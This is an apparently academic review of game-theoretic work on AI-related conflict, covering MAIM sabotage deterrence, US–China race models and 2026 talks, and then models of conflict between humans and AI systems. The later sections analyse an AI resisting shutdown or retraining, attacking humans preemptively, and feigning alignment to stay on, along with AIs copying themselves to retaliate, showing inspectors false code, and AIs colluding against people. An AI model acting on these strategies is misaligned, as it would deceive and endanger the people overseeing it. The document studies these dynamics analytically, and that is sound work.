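Despite its name, MAIM works differently from MAD. Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, while under MAIM it threatens to attack a rival's AI project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and call MAIM preemption, comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strictly speaking, the threatened attack is preventive rather than preemptive, because its purpose is to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

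The difference affects how reliable the threat has to be. In an invented example, finishing first is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and staying out is worth nothing. If sabotage only wrecks the project, the state should go ahead unless it thinks the sabotage is more than 95 per cent likely to succeed. In the earlier nuclear example, a 0.2 per cent risk of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker. If the state would also lose 400 in wider hostilities, any risk above 19 per cent is enough to deter it. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from the threat of wider hostilities, at the top of the escalation ladder, where a mistake would do the most harm.

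Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND made a similar objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can still push a determined state towards less risky methods, or make it spend money on protection instead of research. This is plausible, but changing how a state pursues a project is a more modest aim than keeping any state from trying.

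Sabotage gives little first-strike advantage in the sense used here, because destroying a data centre leaves the victim's hackers and missiles intact, so the victim can respond in kind. The prospect of retaliation may still not deter a state that is losing the race, since that state would lose less in the exchange than its rival. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller compares such an exchange to trading a rook for the opponent's queen.

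### Seeing what a rival is building

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe enough for MAIM to work. He argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are a poor guide to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts and at many laboratories at once. Spies sent to check on a rival's project could also steal its methods, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as theft.

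Even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose one in twenty suspicious data centres houses a dangerous project, and spies flag 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but also 10 per cent of the others. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged sites would be dangerous. Arnold's own example is a Chinese stockpile of chips for a national cloud service, which American officials mistake for a push to build superintelligence.

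He also expects a leading state to spread false evidence that it is behind, to avoid sabotage. This is the usual incentive to hide preparations when the first to finish wins. He fears that each side might then attack because it expects the other to attack first. That spiral seems less likely than a false alarm, since an attack on data centres would not protect the attacker from retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a facility was complying. This would ease the conflict between verification and secrecy if both sides trusted the software.

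### Red lines and the time to act

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting the development of advanced AI, argues that the case for inspections is circular. He says that threatening a rival's AI projects is supposed to win access to them, but a state needs that access to know which projects to threaten. It might have to threaten something unrelated to AI instead, which would be more dangerous.

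Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the action that triggers a response. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the line must be easy to monitor and to communicate. He thinks fully automated AI research fails as a red line because a state that waits for it responds as late as possible. AI already helps researchers, and that help can grow gradually without any single step seeming to justify an attack. A model trained for ordinary programming may also prove good at AI research, and developers can improve it further after training.

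In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. This example supports some vagueness, but rivals might not recognise when the last part of a research process has been automated, as they would if a power grid were taken down.

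Neither side of this exchange discusses one advantage of slow progress. If a rival gains strength gradually, the balance of power shifts only slightly in any one month, and in Powell's model a small shift gives a declining state less reason to fight. The pressure to attack may therefore be weakest in the cases where it is hardest to say when to attack.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for instance at making advanced chips or concentrating many of them in one place. Rivals could see those activities more easily and would have longer to respond. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of AI along with the danger.

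### Sabotage that fails or escalates

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, visible attacks, identifiable attackers, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: an ability to retaliate that survives an attack, retaliation that works, and continued state control of weapons.

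Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong standard. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state loses its project whether or not it discovers who sabotaged it. They are right about the state that owns the project, but fear of retaliation may still deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of starting a nuclear war through sabotage.

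A saboteur can reduce that risk by staying hidden, but Mueller observes that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. A few exercises are weak evidence, since their designers have to guess how well sabotage works. Delay may also be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want MAIM to last only until states can agree on something easier to verify.

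### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, examines why states race at all and leaves out sabotage. It models two countries trying to build AGI, defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a cautious pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

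If the rival is cautious, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c* by accelerating. If the rival accelerates, the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) by accelerating too, because it bears the cost *c* whether or not it accelerates. These are the predatory and preemptive incentives from the earlier models, with acceleration in place of attack.

In the next table, A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the preemptive incentive is always 16. P is a country's payoff when both countries are cautious, F when it accelerates alone, W when both accelerate and S when only its rival does.

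| Cost *c* | P | F | W | S | Game | Accelerate if the rival's chance of doing so is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0% |
| 25 | 60 | 51 | 35 | 19 | Stag hunt | 36% |
| 40 | 60 | 36 | 20 | 4 | Stag hunt | 60% |

Abraham and colleagues find that mutual caution is stable once *c* exceeds the gain from accelerating, as in the second and third rows. They assume both countries have the same information. With slight uncertainty of the kind Chassang and Padró i Miquel studied, *c* would have to be at least 32 here, twice that gain, so only the third row would be safe.

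Disagreement about the danger is worse. If one government puts *c* at 10 and the other puts it at 40, the first always accelerates, and the second then does better by accelerating too. Convincing only one government of the risk is therefore not enough to prevent a race.

In a version with many rounds, AGI could arrive in any round, and a country can punish its rival for accelerating by accelerating from then on. In the first row, if the countries' pace doesn't affect what they earn from AI before AGI arrives, this threat deters acceleration as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 per cent. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice and respond, so quicker detection makes cooperation easier. The threat weakens as AGI seems closer, because the race may end before the punishment begins.

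Abraham and colleagues also assume that AGI is certain to arrive, that only one country develops it, and that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one. They acknowledge that changing these assumptions could change the game. For example, if *c* were 10 when one country accelerated and 30 when both did, the first row would become a game of chicken.

### A coming shift in power

The leader in the race could offer to share the benefits of superintelligence, but no one could make it keep that promise. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja write that American promises would not reassure Russia, and that a state with a weak AI programme might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

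The severity of the problem depends on how large and sudden the shift would be. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far ahead, since China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote and could probably steal American models. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability when progress accelerates. If research sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

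Leaders' beliefs about the shift may matter more than its true size. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use themselves, in which case an attack would make no sense. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, also in that volume, argues that speed itself is the danger because competitors neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but states have little reason to be open while they fear sabotage.

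### Could AI undo mutually assured destruction?

The shift would be smaller if the losers of the race could still destroy the winner's cities. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that they probably could. To prevent this, a state with better AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, disable their command systems, or shoot down whatever the rival launched in return.

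Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and the oceans are so large and noisy that submarines occasionally collide without detecting each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them, but defenders could respond with decoys and recordings of submarine noise. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would still have about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

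Missiles on trucks are easier to find, and AI is well suited to sorting through satellite images, but a defender can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or drive faster. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He considers cyberattacks on command networks the most uncertain threat, though some states have prepared for those too. British submarines carry sealed instructions for use if the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

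An attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation. Fearon makes the same point in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, and adds that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A larger economy or better drones may not help much there. These arguments rest mainly on physics, countermeasures and the fact that an attacker can't test the full operation, so better AI models alone don't make them wrong.

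Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that AI could make submarines detectable, locate mobile launchers or perfect missile defence. Their strongest argument is that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military invention at once. Winter-Levy accepts that periods of vulnerability could open if AI advances faster than states can adapt. A rival would see millions of new sensors going into the sea, but better analysis of existing satellite data would be especially hard to notice.

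Winter-Levy and Lalwani's requirement that an attacker be nearly certain of success also fits peacetime best. In a crisis, a state that expects an attack may strike with much less confidence, as the deterrence models showed. Some American strategists also see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, so they might value a first strike that destroyed most of an enemy's weapons. AI could therefore make crises more dangerous even if it never makes a disarming strike reliable. A government that fears for its command network may also let junior officers launch weapons as a safeguard, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

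### Proposals for arms control

An example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* shows why AI is harder to inspect than missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can establish what an AI system will do. The paper describes confidence-building measures as an alternative when it is too early for formal limits. States would tell each other about their military AI without agreeing to restrict it.

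Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, apply their argument about dual-use technology to AI and agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to it. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware or watermarks that inspectors could verify. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. If this worked, inspectors could learn what a system was for without examining everything it did. A state planning to cheat would still have a strong incentive to label military software as civilian.

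### American and Chinese talks in 2026

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

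The dialogue is what game theorists call cheap talk, since it binds nobody. In the RAND model, talk about intentions would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but talk about risks could change the game if it persuaded both governments that *c* was high. But each government also has a motive to exaggerate the danger so that the other will slow down. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* notes that President Trump had dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity and had recently asked American companies not to slow down, while Xi stressed human control. If these statements reflect what the two men believe, they disagree about *c*, the case in which caution fails.

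The incident channel addresses a problem in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where one side can mistake the other's accident for aggression. The channel could be useful if states adopted anything like MAIM, because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons and a government might suspect sabotage. A saboteur could use the channel to deny responsibility, so the channel's value would depend on whether the two sides also exchanged evidence.

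Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of China's state news agency, which quoted Xi more generally on keeping AI under human control.

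A rule that humans must decide whether to launch resembles the measures against launching on a false warning, because it gives someone like Petrov a chance to doubt the computer. It also makes the threat of retaliation less credible than it would be if retaliation were automatic. Neither side can easily check whether the other is following the rule, so for now it is closer to a declaration than to the verified restraints in the formal models.

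Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. These limits slow a rival's progress without an attack, and chips are easier to track than algorithms. But the limits don't reassure China, and a state that expects to lose the race has more reason to consider sabotage.

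## Theoretical work on conflict in which AI systems are a party

A few theorists ask what would happen if an AI system had its own goals and could decide for itself whether to attack. Analyses of rival states, by contrast, treat AI as a prize or a weapon. These theorists apply models of war to conflicts between people and AIs, and among AIs. Nobody has data on such conflicts, so the work consists of theorems about simplified games and conjectures about how closely real systems would resemble them.

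### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein set out the best-known model, which treats humanity and AI as two players. They assume the AI is roughly as capable as people, that its owners can't reliably control it, and that it can't be sure of winning a war.

Under current law, such a system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner is better off shutting it down or retraining it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. Since the police and the army would take the owner's side, it also has reason to disable people in general. In the model, shutdown and retraining both count as attacks on the AI, and each side wants its attack to be permanent so that the other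 can't recover and retaliate.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| **People attack** | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side is better off attacking than waiting, by 2,000 if its opponent is peaceful and by 1,000 if its opponent attacks. Both therefore attack and end with 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each would have had if neither attacked. In this prisoner's dilemma, reassurance wouldn't help, because each side would attack even if it were sure the other was peaceful. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help either, since it already expects people to shut it down.

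Salib and Goldstein chose a prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, and they accept that a stag hunt or a game of chicken might fit instead. Their model shows what follows if both sides are tempted to attack as well as afraid of being attacked, but it doesn't establish that they would be.

### Trade in place of a peace treaty

One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting people make them work. In the model, this could leave people with 3,500 and an obedient AI with 1,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than 3,000. The AI would also know that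 people would be tempted to withdraw a protection that lowered their own payoff.

A contract not to attack would be worthless too because, as with Fearon's gunslingers, nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful betrayal. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make small, ordinary contracts that courts can enforce, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing time. An AI would also need rights to own property and to sue, or people could confiscate its earnings.

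Each exchange in the model is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more from trade than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace is possible.

This result depends on how much future trade is worth. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, all future trade is worth 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. The chance would have to be below 0.06 per cent for trade to be worth more. The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, it would do best to trade for as long as that was profitable and attack shortly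 before trade ended.

Fear can cause a war even when trade is worth more than an attack. By Chassang and Padró i Miquel's test, the loss from breaking the peace must exceed the preemptive incentive of 1,000. Trade would therefore have to be worth more than 6,000, which takes just over 2,000 exchanges.

Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. This gives their idea some support, but human trading partners can rarely eliminate each other and take over the whole economy.

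### Why bargaining might fail

Goldstein (2025) asks in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* why people and AIs might fail to agree on a division of resources that both would prefer to war. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of the resources, both prefer any deal that gives each more than 40 per cent.

But if each side is 70 per cent confident of winning, each expects war to bring it 56 per cent of what is being divided, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks disagreement about who would win is especially likely with AI. Test scores are a poor guide to how a system would fight, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and a biological weapon that kills people may not harm a computer. People who think of AI as a tool may also not consider that it could win.

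Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes both spare cities or stop at a river, because they can see an obvious line and have similar things to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. With Goldstein's illustrative numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. He suggests creating symmetry, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of computers. The list would work only if AIs valued those computers and couldn't easily move elsewhere.

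### An opponent that keeps getting stronger

Goldstein's other main worry is that power could shift rapidly from people to AI systems. AI improves with more data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may help to improve itself. People who expect such a shift might attack while they could still win. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose could add to the danger, because an AI that earns money can buy chips, weapons and influence.

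Powell's model of shifting power shows when trade could outweigh this. In the earlier example, a rise in one side's chance of winning from 30 to 70 per cent shifts 0.32 of the prize, while peace saves only 0.20. If peace also preserves trade worth 0.15, it saves 0.35 in total, and the declining side no longer has to fight. But if trade also helped the rising side reach a 90 per cent chance of winning, the shift would be 0.48 and the declining side would still attack.

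Salib and Goldstein reply that their model predicts conflict without rights anyway, so granting rights can at worst delay it. They concede that a delay could be disastrous if the AI became unbeatable in the meantime. Their reply also depends on the assumption that humans and AIs start in a prisoner's dilemma. If people could have kept the peace or stayed in control without granting rights, helping the AI grow stronger adds a danger. To limit that danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private. They also point out that a court can fine an AI that owns something, whereas an AI that expects deletion has nothing to lose.

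An AI that could win without losses and had no use for human labour would have no reason to avoid conflict. Salib and Goldstein accept this but think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful. They compare an AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and pays an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return, even though she could do it herself in half an hour. An AI that was short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines and save its chips for more valuable work. If it were short of electricity, which people also need, it might do better to take theirs. The comparison explains why trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not why it would be better than seizing what they own.

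People could also prepare to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI took over. Suppose a victorious AI would end up with nothing if the device worked. With the payoffs above, the AI would then do worse by attacking peaceful people than by leaving them alone, provided the device had more than a 40 per cent chance of working. But the device doesn't protect the AI, so people would still gain by attacking it, and it would still have a reason to strike first.

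### Off-switches and honesty

People could try to make AI safer by insisting on an off-switch. Goldstein points out that a bargain over an off-switch is a bargain over power, because an AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker and so less able to make people keep their side of the deal.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer critics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fear that giving AI rights would make it harder to switch off. They argue that American law could recognise an AI as a person and still allow people to suspend it, much as it allows quarantine, if they stored everything needed to restart it. An AI that believed somebody would restart it would lose less by waiting to be attacked, so it would have less reason to strike first.

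The shutdown game that Ward and colleagues use to illustrate deception shows why an AI might hide its goals. The AI is equally likely to be aligned (it wants to help people) or unaligned. It gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It also gains 1 by acting on its own goals and loses 1 by acting against them. An unaligned AI therefore gets 9 (10 − 1) if it pretends to be helpful and stays on, but −9 (1 − 10) if it acts on its goals and is shut down. Both types therefore help, and the human can't tell from the AI's behavior which type it is.

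*Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that legal rights would give AIs a reason to be open about such goals. In the shutdown game, an unaligned AI that was sure of staying on would get 11 by acting openly, compared with the 9 it gets by pretending. But the human gains 1 by shutting down an unaligned AI and loses 1 by leaving it on, so once the AI had revealed itself, the human would want to break the promise not to shut it down.

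Salib and Goldstein suggest making such promises more believable by granting rights early, while AIs are still weak. People would be paying for work they could have taken for nothing, which might be a costly signal of good intentions. But a government that planned to revoke the rights later could also profit from trade in the meantime, so the signal might not separate sincere governments from insincere ones.

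These proposals also assume that the AI's goals will stay the same. Alexander and Simon note that AIs with human-level intelligence may be able to change their own values on reflection, as people do. An AI that expects its goals to change has less reason to care about future trade, just as it would if it expected trade to end. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes giving AIs ownership of the computing resources they need to exist, asks why a superintelligence would stay loyal once it owned them. One of its answers, that AIs would need legal protection from each other, is plausible as long as no single AI can defeat all the others.

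### Programs that read each other

Two AIs, unlike two governments, might be able to read the code that determines each other's decisions. Game theorists study this with *program games*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium*, which Tennenholtz defined in 2004, is a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different one.

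*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a simple program by McAfee. Adapted to a possible attack, the program waits if the other player's program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, peace is worth 3, a surprise attack 5, a simultaneous clash 0 and being surprised −5. If both players submit McAfee's program, both wait and get 3. A player who submits a different program in the hope of getting 5 receives at most 0, because the other player's program attacks.

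Peace is therefore provably an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. The gunslinger problem does not arise because the response comes at the same moment as the betrayal.

The commitment has to be conditional. A program that always waits would invite an attack, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that one-sided commitments never produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. This need for conditions limits how much the result can help people. They could perhaps read an AI's code, but they have no code to show it, so the AI couldn't make its restraint depend on theirs in the same way.

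Readable code also makes peace possible but not certain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes a theorem that any equilibrium of the original game in which the players don't randomise remains an equilibrium when they submit programs. So if both submit a program that always attacks, neither gains by changing it.

McAfee's program is fragile too, because one extra space in the other program's code would make it attack. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a sturdier approach, in which each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes it possible for both to find the proofs they need, even if their code differs. Programs can also simulate each other. According to the same paper, simulation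 can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave the players worse off by making new threats possible.

Peace between AIs is not necessarily good for people, because the methods that keep AIs from fighting each other could also hold together an alliance of AIs against people. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways so that they find it harder to act together, but this might also make it harder for them to avoid fighting each other.

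### Revealing secrets on conditions

Research on program games had mostly assumed that the players knew each other's strength and motives. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lets each player reveal private information only if the other has committed to respond in a certain way.

An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose one AI has a secret weapon that gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 5 per cent of what they are disputing. If it reveals the weapon, its rival can prepare and reduce that chance to 50 per cent. If it keeps the secret, the rival won't offer more than half, and they fight. A third option is for its program to reveal the weapon only to a program that will accept 20 per cent once it has seen the proof. The stronger AI then gets 80 per cent instead of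 the 75 it could expect from war, and the weaker gets 20 instead of 15.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agreements of this kind can reach outcomes in which no player could be made better off without making another worse off, even in hindsight. The agreements don't need a mediator. The paper also describes programs that can carry them out, and a player who switches to a different program gains at most a little. As with McAfee's program, the theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, but not that AIs would choose them.

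### Copies and the second strike

The proofs about program games don't cover an AI that can copy itself to survive an attack. The table applies the earlier models to this case, so its entries are conjectures about real systems.

| | How it could discourage a first strike | How it could encourage one |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Surviving copies could retaliate | An AI could multiply its forces quickly, so its rivals might attack early |
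| Readable code | A rival could see an attack coming, or see that retaliation was certain | A rival could find weaknesses, or learn where the copies are |

If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding and deleting each of 100 copies, and the outcomes were independent, at least one copy would survive 99.4 per cent of the time. But identical copies share the same flaws, so a method that disabled one might disable them all. To retaliate, a surviving copy would also need computers, electricity and some means of doing damage. A copy that is merely stored somewhere meets Wohlstetter's requirement that a retaliatory force survive the attack, but fails most of his others.

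This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to deny AIs a right to copy themselves. The restriction would slow the shift in power, but it would keep the AI vulnerable and so preserve its reason to strike first. A stored backup of the kind Alexander and Simon describe might be a compromise, since it would protect the AI's existence without giving it the means to retaliate.

### The race to commit first

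The ability to make binding commitments can also be dangerous. In the game of chicken from the first section, a player gets 5 if its rival gives way, −5 if it gives way itself, and −50 if both attack. An AI that visibly binds itself to attack leaves its rival a choice between −5 and −50, so the rival gives way. Each AI therefore has an incentive to bind itself first. This creates a *commitment race*, in which the advantage comes from committing first rather than attacking first. If both AIs bind themselves before reading each other's code, both get −50.

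More reliable commitments could make the problem worse. In Baliga and Sjöström's version of chicken, war follows if both sides succeed in committing themselves. If code raised each side's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent, and both still tried, the chance of war would rise from 25 to 81 per cent.

Program equilibrium doesn't solve the problem of AIs racing to commit first, because it assumes that neither player can bind itself before the other chooses a program. An AI could adopt a rule of never giving way to a rival that committed first. This would make racing pointless if every rival knew about the rule in time. But the rule is itself a commitment, and it leads to disaster if a rival commits before learning of it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* studies the related problem of programs that fail to settle on the same equilibrium. How often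 real AIs would race in this way is still a matter of conjecture.

### Is this the code that is running?

The theorems about program games assume that each program sees the code that will actually make the other's decision. An AI could show a peaceful program and run a different one, replace the program after inspection, or leave the attack to an uninspected copy. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that revealing source code may be impractical. Even genuine code might not be enough because, as Goldstein notes, training produces systems whose plans people can't easily read by examining their internals.

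The larger the first-strike advantage, the more reliable an inspection must be. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an honest program gets 3. A false one gets 5 if it passes inspection and 0 if it doesn't, so lying is the better choice unless the inspection catches more than 40 per cent of false programs. If a successful surprise attack were worth 50, the inspection would have to catch more than 94 per cent. If the victim could still destroy the attacker afterwards, the two AIs could keep the peace with much less inspection.
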